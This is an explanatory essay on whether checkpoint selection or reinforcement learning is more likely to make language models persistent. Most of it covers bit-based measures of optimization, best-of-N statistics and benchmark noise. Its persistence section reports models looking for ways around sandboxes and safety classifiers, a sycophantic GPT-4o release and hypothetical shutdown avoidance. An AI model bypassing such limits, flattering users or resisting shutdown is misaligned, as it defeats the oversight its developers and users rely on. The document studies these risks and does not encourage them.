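# Checkpoint selection and reinforcement learning compared as sources of optimization pressure on AI models

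## The two processes and the question about persistence

A large language model is a program that continues text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers who want a model to handle long tasks can train it further with a form of reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding it when it completes a task and adjusting the weights to make success more likely. Or they can use checkpoint selection, in which they save copies of the weights at several points in training (checkpoints), test them all and keep the one that scores best.

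Both methods favour models that succeed at long tasks, and success at a long task may depend partly on not giving up. Either method could therefore make a model more persistent than its developers intended, perhaps persistent enough to work around limits that people have set or to resist a shutdown. Judging which method is the more likely source requires knowing what each method does to a model and when.

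### From raw text to a release

Few developers publish the whole sequence, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger of the family's two reasoning models, Olmo 3 Think 32B, is a good one to trace through the sequence.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in trillions of tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code. The training program keeps adjusting the weights to make the right token more probable. Two shorter stages of the same kind follow: midtraining, on a smaller body of text with a lot of mathematics and code, and an extension on long documents. The result is a base model, which has a great deal of knowledge but mostly just continues text and doesn't reliably do what a user asks.

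Selection has already started by this point. The Olmo team ran midtraining twice in parallel, merged the two results, and used evaluations to decide which checkpoint to carry forward. Merging is a borderline case between selection and training because averaging the weights of several checkpoints produces weights that no training run reached, but no reward or error signal acts on them during the merge. It is simplest to count the merged checkpoint as one more candidate, where a candidate is any checkpoint or separately trained variant that a developer could choose to keep or release. The Olmo team's merged checkpoint outscored both of the checkpoints it was made from on most of the team's measures.

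The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. For Olmo 3 Think, these examples contained long written-out reasoning before the answer. The team ran this stage at four learning rates (the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step), then took about half a day to evaluate, merge and check the four resulting sets of weights and decide what went forward. In preference tuning, which follows, the model trains on pairs of responses, one better than the other, and its weights shift toward producing the better one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this later part of training, says that teams working on agents and checkable reasoning usually skip preference tuning and go straight from an instruction-following model to RL.

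RL is the last stage that changes Olmo's weights. After the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another three weeks and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The later checkpoint scored about twenty points higher than the earlier one on a test of following precise instructions and about five points lower on a test of chat quality. A developer who judged by chat quality alone would have kept the earlier checkpoint, and that choice would not have changed the weights of either one.

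Companies that keep their methods private describe the same basic process in different terms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 mentions "snapshots" from various points in training and a "production release candidate". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes putting a candidate through automated tests, then hands-on sessions with staff, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. These steps end in a decision to release the model or hold it back. They can lead to more training, but they don't themselves change the model.

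Having many checkpoints doesn't imply hard selection, though, because selection happens only where candidates compete for the same place and somebody drops the losers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model whose developers published a checkpoint from every stage, but those checkpoints are successive states of one model rather than competitors. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two RL runs that started from different fine-tuned checkpoints and produced two deployable models, one that answers directly and one that reasons first. The developers wanted both, so the two models weren't competing either.

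### Episodes, rewards and benchmarks

An episode is one full attempt at a task during training, from the model's first token to the reward. For example, a model fixing a bug in a program reads some files, makes an edit, runs the program, reads the error message, makes another edit, and eventually declares the work finished. Tests then run automatically, and the reward is one if they pass and zero if they fail. This is outcome RL, in which the reward depends on whether the task got done and usually arrives once, at the end.

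Outcome RL uses a single reward at the end of each attempt to change a model's weights. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for tool use and software work. The model makes sixteen separate attempts at the same prompt. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others, then shifts the weights to make the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the developers kept only prompts on which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Outcome RL therefore depends on variation between attempts by one model. *What Broke & Why* calls RL "a sculptor, not a source", which fits, because behaviour that never appears in any attempt can't earn a reward.

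A reward of this kind depends only on the outcome, so it credits everything in the attempt, good and bad. If the model makes a foolish edit, recovers from it and passes the tests, both the edit and the recovery get credit. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) treats this as a known weakness, since models can reach high accuracy through spurious shortcuts or invalid reasoning. One of its remedies is to reward a correct answer only when every step leading to it is also correct. That is feasible for the structured reasoning problems in the paper, but it is much harder to define a correct step in a day's work on a large code base.

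A long task has many steps that depend on one another and would take a skilled person hours or more. Human time is the usual measure of length because it can be compared across kinds of work, whereas the amount of text written varies greatly between models. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model on such a task may produce an enormous amount of text before it receives a single success-or-failure result.

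A benchmark resembles the tasks used in RL, but developers use it to measure finished weights, not to change them. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. In the *Priming* experiments, the RL tasks included software repair, and the resulting checkpoints were then tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made of real bug reports. When developers also use such scores to decide which checkpoint to keep, the same kind of success influences both training and selection, which makes the two pressures easy to confuse.

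### Three things that go by the name of persistence

Task persistence means continuing to work on an assigned task after failures or setbacks. For example, a model that runs into an error might read the error message and try a different fix. Customers want as much of this persistence as they can get.

On another street the courier finds a locked gate with a notice telling deliveries to wait outside, and he climbs over it and delivers the parcel. This is persistence past limits, which means pursuing a goal by going around a restriction that people have set. A model can do the equivalent when a security rule keeps it from finishing a task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that one internal model often kept looking for ways around its sandbox (the sealed-off environment meant to contain it) where earlier models would have stopped and returned to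 the user.

Now suppose the courier hears that the depot plans to take him off the round, so he switches off his phone to avoid the call. This is self-continuation, which means acting to avoid shutdown, replacement or modification. The act is the same whether he did it because he likes the job or only because he wanted to finish today's deliveries, and either may be true.

Self-continuation is best kept separate from persistence past limits, even though an order to stop is also a limit that people have set. A model can break a rule to fulfill its user's request without any tendency to protect itself. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 5, for example, caught rare attempts to get around safety classifiers and network restrictions, which the company judged were aimed at finishing the user's task and not at any independent goal. This is a developer's interpretation of its own model's motives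 and should be treated with caution, but if it is right, the model bypassed limits without trying to avoid being stopped.

Any of these acts can occur without a disposition, which is a tendency that shows itself across situations, including ones unlike those in training. A model that retries failed code all afternoon but abandons a library search at the first dead end has a habit of persisting at coding. Before crediting it with a disposition to persist, we would want to see it keep going in the library search and in other settings where it wasn't trained, so one dramatic episode isn't enough.

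### The claim, and two routes to it

Something usually goes wrong during a long task, such as a test failing or a promising approach leading nowhere. A model that stops there fails the task, so models that keep going should pass more often. Anything that rewards passing may therefore favour persistence, whether or not any developer intended this.

Optimization pressure can make persistence more likely through training. When an attempt hits a setback, it earns a reward only if the model carries on, so the update makes carrying on more probable. The pressure can also act through selection. Some candidates happen to carry on a little more than others and score a little higher, and the developer keeps one of them. This doesn't change how persistent any candidate is, so if all the candidates were equally persistent, choosing among them could add no persistence, however many there were. Researchers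 often express pressures like these in bits, but the bits they count for training and for selection aren't necessarily the same kind of quantity.

There are decent reasons to doubt the claim. The obvious alternative explanation for a rising pass rate is skill. A model that writes correct code the first time has nothing to recover from, so if rewards mostly build skill, pass rates can rise while persistence stays the same. Persistence alone may not help much either, since resubmitting the same broken fix will keep failing. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* hypothesises that persistence, adaptability and dexterity are among a few abilities that contribute to performance on long tasks, and tests the idea with small artificial tasks. Of the results it reports, those from a test of adaptability matched software benchmark scores most closely. This is a correlation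 from preliminary work, but it hints that long tasks could favour changing course after a failure, which is only part of what people mean by persistence.

The more worrying version of the claim concerns generality. Some writers on AI safety hold that skill at long tasks and "wanting" go together. A system wants an outcome, in this purely behavioural sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the discussion of *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that this overstates the connection. He agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in that sense, but doubted that every long task demonstrates it. Writing a story with foreshadowing, for instance, is a long task with few obstacles, since the author only has to decide what will happen and then plant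 the hints. It therefore matters a great deal which long tasks a developer rewards. Persistence is useful in tasks with obstacles, but a model gets practice at getting around people only in tasks that include human restrictions.

### Why the source matters

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model markedly sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. The case concerns flattery rather than persistence, but it shows what can go wrong in practice. OpenAI later found fault with both the training and the decision to release. The company believes that a new reward signal used in training, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, helped weaken the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, the automated tests looked good and trial users liked the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test in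 the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update.

According to OpenAI, training produced the flattery, and the release decision let it through but did not create it. The same distinction applies to persistence. Checkpoint selection counts as a source of persistence only if the candidates that developers keep are more persistent than the ones they drop.

A developer can test for an effect of training by comparing a model's persistence just before and just after RL, and outsiders can do the same for models like Instella-MoE and Olmo 3, whose intermediate checkpoints are public. Testing for an effect of selection requires access to the rejected candidates, which few people outside a company ever see. If the rejected candidates are just as persistent as the selected one, then choosing among them didn't cause the persistence.

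The remedies also differ. A problem that comes from training calls for different rewards or tasks, and probably another training run. If the problem comes from selection, developers may only need to add a test for the unwanted trait to the release decision and choose another candidate, if a suitable one exists. After the trouble with its long-running model, OpenAI addressed both processes. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long stretches of work and built new evaluations from the incidents. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The monitor helps whether the problem came from training or selection, but it doesn't prevent the next model from having the same problem.

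## What a bit of optimization measures

A bit is one halving of a set of possibilities. Choosing one of 32 candidates takes five halvings, so the choice amounts to five bits, and choosing one of n amounts to log2(n) bits. Writers on AI use bits to express how hard a process has pushed a model in some direction, but they count at least four different things: the rarity of the result, the distance the model's behaviour moved (KL divergence), the information in the feedback, and the size of the change to the weights. The same event can come out at 5 bits on one of these measures and at hundreds of billions on another.

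### Rarity of the result

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed the rarity measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, and a baseline, meaning the probability of each outcome if nothing were optimizing. Take the outcome that actually happened, add up the baseline probability of every outcome at least as good, and count how many halvings it takes to get down to that share:

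rarity = −log2(share of possibilities at least as good as the result)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such proposals, gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good (the second-best itself and the best), so reaching it counts as 2 bits.

The measure depends only on how outcomes are ranked, so the second-best outcome gets 2 bits whether it is nearly perfect or barely better than the third. The review tried to fix this by weighting each outcome by how much better it is than the worst one, but then adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability could push the figure arbitrarily close to zero. The review ended without a replacement.

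Choosing the baseline is a more serious problem. In the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that working out the right default distribution is basically the entire problem. This also applies to AI models. Suppose a developer keeps the most persistent of 32 checkpoints from the end of one training run. Its rarity is 5 bits against those 32 checkpoints, but only 1 bit against candidates from all the developer's runs, if half of them are at least as persistent. Against random settings of the weights, nearly all of which produce gibberish, its rarity would be enormous. All three figures are correct, but each means very little unless the baseline is stated.

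Rarity also doesn't measure effort. An early critic of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the measure doesn't include the number of trials. A later commenter distinguished power, which is visible in the results regardless of the search that produced them, from effort or pressure, which depends on the particular searcher and the resources each try takes. A 5-bit result can occur by luck on the first try. A rare result also doesn't identify its cause. Another commenter imagined knowing that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone does that well only about once in a thousand tries.

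Later proposals also use a starting distribution but compare different things with it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores an agent by how much better a given goal predicts its choices than a uniform guess would, and allows for agents that pursue the goal with any level of competence. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimizing power as a parameter that reweights an initial distribution by value. In its example with four states, a power of 0 leaves the distribution unchanged, a power of 1 makes the two better states more likely, and a power of 10 makes only the best state more likely. This parameter isn't a number of bits, and its effect depends on how much the states differ in value, so it would have no effect if all four had the same value.

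### KL divergence

KL divergence compares the whole distribution of outputs before the process acted with the whole distribution afterwards. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, then averaging the results, weighted by the new probabilities. If a model carries on after an error half the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards, the KL divergence for that decision is 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Ten such independent decisions would add up to 5.3 bits, so a KL figure depends on whether it is measured per token, per response or per task.

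To see how KL divergence differs from rarity, picture a very large pool of possible candidates, all equally likely and no two with the same score. A developer draws 32 at random and keeps the best. Only one of the 32 is as good as the winner, so its rarity within the batch is 5 bits. The KL divergence between drawing one candidate at random and keeping the best of 32 is smaller:

log2(32) − (31/32) × 1.443 ≈ 3.6 bits

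The factor 1.443 converts nats, the units of the natural logarithm, into bits.

The missing 1.4 bits arise because the winner usually isn't the best candidate in the pool. If the whole pool is ranked from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a candidate at rank u that is in the batch beats the other 31 with probability u^31. Keeping the best of 32 therefore makes that candidate 32 × u^31 times as likely to be selected as a single random draw would. At the top of the pool the multiplier is 32, which is the full 5 bits. Below about the 89th percentile it is less than one, so those candidates become less likely than before. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this multiplier over the actual winners, some of which are mediocre. About 36% of batches contain nothing from the top thirty-second of the pool.

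This depends on the 32 being random draws from something larger. If they were the complete list of possibilities, the KL divergence between always picking the top one and picking one at random would also be 5 bits.

### Why extra draws can add nothing

The general formula, log(n) − (n−1)/n in nats, comes from work on best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n responses to a prompt and a scoring program keeps the best one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though researchers had commonly used it as the exact value.

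Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, 0 and 1, where 1 is better. If we draw n times and keep the best, the result is 0 only if every draw was 0, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the result becomes almost certain to be 1, but the true KL divergence never exceeds 1 bit because certainty rules out only one of two equally likely outcomes. The formula gives 3.6 bits for 32 draws and about 8.6 bits for 1,024 draws, and it keeps growing with n.

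The formula becomes inaccurate when draws repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. With 32 draws and no output more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.002 nats, which is negligible. That probability limit usually holds for long written responses but not for yes-or-no answers.

Even when a model's outputs are all distinct, the KL divergence can fall below the bound if many of them get the same score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the same bound from the data processing inequality, a general theorem that passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the KL divergence between them. The proof gives equality when there are infinitely many outputs and the score varies continuously, without ties. A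 pass-or-fail score has only two values, so ties are common. If half of a model's attempts pass, choosing at random among those that pass gives at most 1 bit, however many different programs the model writes.

The same inequality applies to choosing among models. Users see only the text a checkpoint produces. Measured by KL divergence, selection can't change the distribution of that text more than it changes the distribution over checkpoints, and it may change it far less. If 32 checkpoints would write nearly the same thing in every situation, picking the top scorer changes almost nothing about what users see, although identifying it still takes 5 bits. Adding another thousand near-copies would raise the count to about 10 bits and barely change the behaviour.

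### Information in the feedback

Feedback is any signal a process receives about how well a model did, such as a reward in training or a benchmark score. Its entropy is the average surprise of the signal, calculated from how likely each possible signal was beforehand. A pass-or-fail reward has an entropy of 1 bit if passing and failing are equally likely, about 0.08 bits if the model passes one time in a hundred, and zero if it always passes.

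The entropy of feedback is an upper limit on the information it can supply about the model, and the actual amount may be much lower. A faulty test that passes or fails at random has a full bit of entropy but reveals nothing about the model. Selection has a similar limit. A developer who learns only which of 32 candidates scored best gets at most 5 bits.

A small amount of information can cause a large change. Doubling the learning rate makes the same reward move the weights roughly twice as far, but the reward carries no more information about the task. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model that separates the number of bits that specify a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want, from optimization pressure, which sets how far an agent's policy may move from a uniform starting distribution. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues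 the proxy without restraint causes a catastrophe unless the number of bits is astronomical. An agent under weaker pressure can use a modest number of bits to improve on existing performance. This result is theoretical and does not come from observing trained systems.

### Size of the change to the weights

The last measure is the length of the shortest description that would let someone turn the old weights into the new ones. For a model with 32 billion 16-bit weights, an uncompressed copy of the new weights takes 512 billion bits. The description can be shorter, depending on what the recipient already has. If they have all 32 checkpoints, they need only the number of the selected one, which takes 5 bits, but if they have none, they need the whole file.

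A recipient who already has the starting weights, the tasks, the training program and the random seeds could in principle rerun the training from a list of the rewards alone. That list would completely describe the change to the weights, and it could be far shorter than the weight file. Each length is correct under its own convention about what the recipient already has.

A change to a model's weights can also take many bits to describe without teaching the model anything. Random noise added to every weight, for example, would have a very long description. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) draws a related distinction between the information a system's internal state holds about its environment and the length of a model's description in bits. The amount of information depends on the range of possible environments considered, while the description length depends on the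 code and, in practice, the computing budget.

### Why the figures don't compare

| Measure | What has to be fixed first | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the result | A ranking and a baseline | How unlikely so good a result was without optimization |
| KL divergence | The distribution before, and the unit of behaviour | A change in behaviour that took place |
| Entropy of the feedback | The probability of each signal beforehand | A ceiling on what the feedback could teach |
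| Length of the weight change | A code, and what the recipient already has | A change in the weights that took place |

The 5 bits of a choice among 32 candidates can't be meaningfully compared with a million bits of reward entropy from a training run. The 5 bits describe how rare a result was, whereas the million bits are an upper limit. The training might have used a tiny part of them, or used most of them on things unrelated to persistence. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't show that training pushed 200,000 times harder, even if both are called "information".

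The same improvement can give very different bit counts depending on how it is measured. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) measures the contribution of each component of an AI system by how many bits it saves in encoding the right answers. In one test, the success rate rose from 68% to 98% with a repair step that used feedback from a checking program. The logarithm of the ratio of those rates is about half a bit, while the paper's rank-based measure gives a saving of about 375 bits per sequence. The paper also considers a component that raises the chance of success from 2^−100 to 2^−10. This is a gain of 90 bits, but it would look useless on a chart of success rates because the system would still fail more than 99.9% of the time. For comparisons across tasks, the paper recommends reporting the distribution, the standard of observation, the budget and the unit along with the bits.

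Comparing the two processes requires a single measure, but that may not be enough. In *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (2022), OpenAI reported that RL in settings such as summarization could typically reach a KL divergence of around 10 nats, or 14 bits, before the true quality of the output began to fall. Best-of-n sampling would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence. This does not necessarily mean that RL had done as much optimizing as 60,000 tries.

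Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give good reasons to resist that conclusion. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimized against the imitations with both RL and best-of-n. For a given amount of improvement, RL moved much further from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. Each RL step starts where the previous one ended, so without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

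Some of that movement may not increase the reward. A model that switches from "Let me try again" to "I'll try again" has changed its distribution of text but is no more persistent. A small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence can measure optimization within one method, but that researchers should not use it to compare amounts of optimization between methods. When they compared RL and best-of-n by the score that both were optimizing, which isn't measured in bits, the two methods looked much more alike. For persistence, the nearest equivalent to that score is the share of setbacks after which a model carries on.

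## How much choosing among checkpoints can do

Suppose a developer tests 27 finished checkpoints on a benchmark and releases the one with the highest score. The tests may produce hundreds of scores and thousands of pages of transcripts, but they only determine which checkpoint is released. All 27 sets of weights were complete before testing began, so the benchmark can influence the released model only through the choice of one checkpoint out of 27.

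### At most log2(N) bits

For a choice among N fixed candidates, the limit of log2(N) bits comes to about 4.75 for 27 candidates and about 20 for a million. In symbols, if B is everything the benchmark recorded, K is the number of the winner and M is the released model, then

information that M carries about B ≤ entropy of K ≤ log2(N)

These bits count only the information in the feedback that gets into the result. A longer or more accurate benchmark makes the best candidate more likely to win but doesn't raise the limit. The choice still leaves out everything else the tests revealed, such as which bugs each model failed to fix.

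The actual amount can be much smaller than the limit, which is reached only if every candidate is equally likely to win. Later checkpoints in a run tend to score higher than earlier ones, so the developer can often guess which will win. If the last of the 27 has a 90% chance of winning and the others share the remaining 10% equally, the result provides less than one bit of information on average.

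Successive rounds of selection add up as long as each one brings new candidates. A developer might pick one of 27 checkpoints, train 27 variants of the winner, pick again, and so on for five rounds. There are 27^5, or about 14 million, possible sequences of choices, so the five rounds provide at most 23.8 bits. Testing the same 27 checkpoints five times leaves the limit at 4.75 bits, because the developer is still choosing one of 27.

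Merging checkpoints by averaging them can increase the number of candidates. There are about 134 million ways to pick which of 27 checkpoints to average, so a developer who could test every merge would have a limit of 27 bits. Nobody can test that many models, but if the developer draws up a short list of merges in advance, the limit is the base-2 logarithm of the list's length.

### How good the best of N is

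Bits don't show how much better the winner is. For that we need to know how widely the candidates differ. If their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best of N beats the average by E standard deviations, where

E = N × ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ is the share of candidates below x. The formula adds up every possible winning score, each weighted by the chance that one candidate gets that score and the other N − 1 score lower.

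| Candidates | Limit in bits | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 4.75 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.86 |

If the candidates' scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 27 will be about two points above average, and the best of a million will be just under five points above. Adding more candidates soon brings little improvement. Doubling the best candidate's margin over the average would take nearly 20,000 candidates, or the same 27 if their scores varied twice as much.

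Real candidates may not follow a bell curve. One of the 27 might come from a new training recipe that works far better than the rest, and choosing it would gain much more than two standard deviations.

Several rounds of selection can also gain more than a single choice with the same limit in bits. Choosing once among 14 million candidates gives a lead of about 5.4 standard deviations. Five rounds of 27 have the same limit but need only 135 candidates, and they could give a lead of 10 if each winner passed its whole advantage on to its variants and each new batch varied as much as the last. Further training, not selection, has to create that new variation.

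### Luck in the winning score

So far we have assumed that the benchmark measures each candidate perfectly. In practice a score is partly luck, and the highest score in a batch probably belongs to a candidate that was both good and lucky, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

Let s be the spread between candidates (the standard deviation of their true levels) and e the standard deviation of the noise in each score. If both are normally distributed, then on average

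apparent lead of the winner = E × √(s² + e²)

true lead of the winner = E × s² / √(s² + e²)

The share of the lead that is real is s² / (s² + e²). If all the candidates are equally good, s is zero and the whole lead is due to luck.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured e for software repair. They ran each combination of three models and two scaffolds (programs that give a model its tools) ten times over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at each of two randomness settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An unchanged model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points.

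Runs still diverged when the deliberate randomness was set to zero, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic can change a word. In one case, two runs of the same model wrote identical text for 93 tokens. Then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and broke it, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

If 27 candidates have a true spread of one point and noise of 1.5 points, the winner will appear to be 3.6 points above average, but its true lead will be about 1.1 points. Averaging nine runs for each candidate would cut the noise to half a point and raise the true lead to 1.8 points, but it would take 121,500 attempts, twice as many as the entire study. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about nine runs of each model to detect a two-point difference reliably, and 36 to detect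 a one-point difference.

A less demanding protection is to retest only the winning checkpoint, whose luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft's teams combine offline benchmarks with hands-on testing and controlled experiments on users, because the benchmarks don't perfectly predict what happens in use. The teams also report that one of their improvements, a 10% drop in the suggestions that users dismissed, was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

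The possible gain depends on s, and published estimates of s vary a lot. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked at the last 30 checkpoints from pretraining a small model with a billion weights. The best and worst of the 30 were only 1.7 points apart on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. If the scores behaved like independent draws from a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.4 points, and picking the best of the 30 would gain less than a point even if none of the variation were luck.

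Separate training runs can differ more. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed, which set the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The variation between runs was roughly twice the benchmark's sampling error, which was ±3.4 points on 1,000 questions. The paper had been comparing recipes on the assumption that the variation between runs was zero.

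In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), by contrast, the scores of three training runs with different seeds varied by only about 0.3 points. Scoring a fixed checkpoint three times gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 1.2 points, even though each score averaged 32 attempts per question, so a developer's choice among the three runs would mostly have been luck.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

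Companies rarely disclose how many candidates they compared, but an outside group found a way to count some of them. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A model's score depends on how often it wins and which models it faces. A model that leads another by 38 points would win about 55% of the votes in a direct match.

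For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 of these matches between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The leaderboard's rules let a company publish its best result and withdraw the others.

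Choosing one of the 27 private variants would provide at most 4.75 bits of selection. It is less clear whether that selection affected the model the public received. Singh and colleagues could not see the private variants' scores, and they point out that companies did not necessarily release the same version that appeared on the leaderboard. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

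Researchers tested the value of a second leaderboard entry by submitting two of Cohere's models twice each. The two copies of the smaller model were identical, yet one scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other developers between them. A 17-point gap is not unusual, since the margins of error were around 20 points, but a company that kept the higher score would have gained those points by luck.

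For the larger model they entered two different variants, both of which had looked like good final candidates in internal tests. The variants scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of the 38-point gap probably reflects a real difference in quality, but the margins of error overlap slightly, so some of it may be noise.

Singh and colleagues also simulated larger batches, but their paper reports the results inconsistently. The summary at the head of the section gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the section's text and the appendix give about 50 points from 20. These results imply a standard deviation among the variants' scores of about 65 points and 27 points, respectively. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique, attributes a third combination to the paper, 100 points from 20 models, so the summary may be left over from an earlier version.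 The figure of 50 points from 20 variants is better supported, though it still comes from a simulation.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the critics had chosen the size of that difference arbitrarily. Arena estimated the effect of testing 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes each, and said it shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

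The two sides are partly talking about different things. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the appendix of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of 17.7 points. It uses an approximation that overestimates the gain for small batches. The exact formula gives about 14, which isn't far from Arena's 11. This gain comes entirely from luck, so it should disappear with enough votes, and both sides agree that it does.

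When the variants really differ, part of the gain remains however many votes come in. The appendix calls this remainder bias too, and it does give the company an advantage over one that could enter only once. But it is also the legitimate part of the gain, because the company has found a variant that voters prefer.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on the same kind of feedback. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights three times, for the same number of steps, and changed only how much of the training data came from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each version with a Llama model on 500 prompts from the leaderboard, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model won 23.5% of the comparisons with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% Arena data, and 49.9% with 70%.

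Going from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 200 points on the leaderboard's scale. If candidates differed with a standard deviation of 27 points, as in the simulation, a candidate 200 points above average would turn up less than once in ten trillion draws. The conversion is rough because an AI judge on a fixed set of prompts isn't the same as the public's votes, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

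This was supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show what RL would have done. The leaderboard also measures which answers people like in a chat, and a model can do well there without having to recover from a failure halfway through a long task. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, where the score went from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with the most.

### Telling similar checkpoints apart on long tasks

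Developers can compare checkpoints much less precisely on long tasks than on short ones. Long tasks are expensive to write and run, so benchmarks contain few of them, and a score from a few tasks is noisy.

The best-known suite belongs to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR uses it to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The version METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

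If a model attempts n tasks once each and passes half of them, the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.25/n). That is about 3 percentage points for all 228 tasks and 9 for the 31 long ones. If one checkpoint passed 17 long tasks and another passed 14, their pass rates would differ by almost 10 points, which could easily be due to chance.

These errors are slightly too large for comparing two similar checkpoints. Both attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one is probably hard for the other, so part of the error cancels. METR also runs each task several times, which reduces the error less than one might expect, because repeating a task that a model always passes or always fails adds no information. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to its own time horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third,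 and had mixed results on the rest.

If the 31 long tasks split the same way for a newer model, and it passes those in the mixed third half the time, only about ten tasks would produce noise between runs. With one attempt per task, that noise is still about 5 points. If 27 checkpoints had a true spread of one point, picking the top scorer would gain about 0.4 points on these tasks. Six attempts per task, the number METR uses, would cut the noise to about 2 points and raise the gain to almost 0.9, but would require about 5,000 attempts at work that takes a skilled person a day or more. A checkpoint that does better on ten particular tasks also may not be better at long tasks in general.

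Long tasks may also vary more from one attempt to the next. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests models on office work in real business software, and scores varied most on complex jobs that involved several applications, where an early mistake can affect more of the later steps. On one task, two models had the same best score, 0.80, but one of them couldn't repeat it, so a developer who saw only their best runs would have rated them equal.

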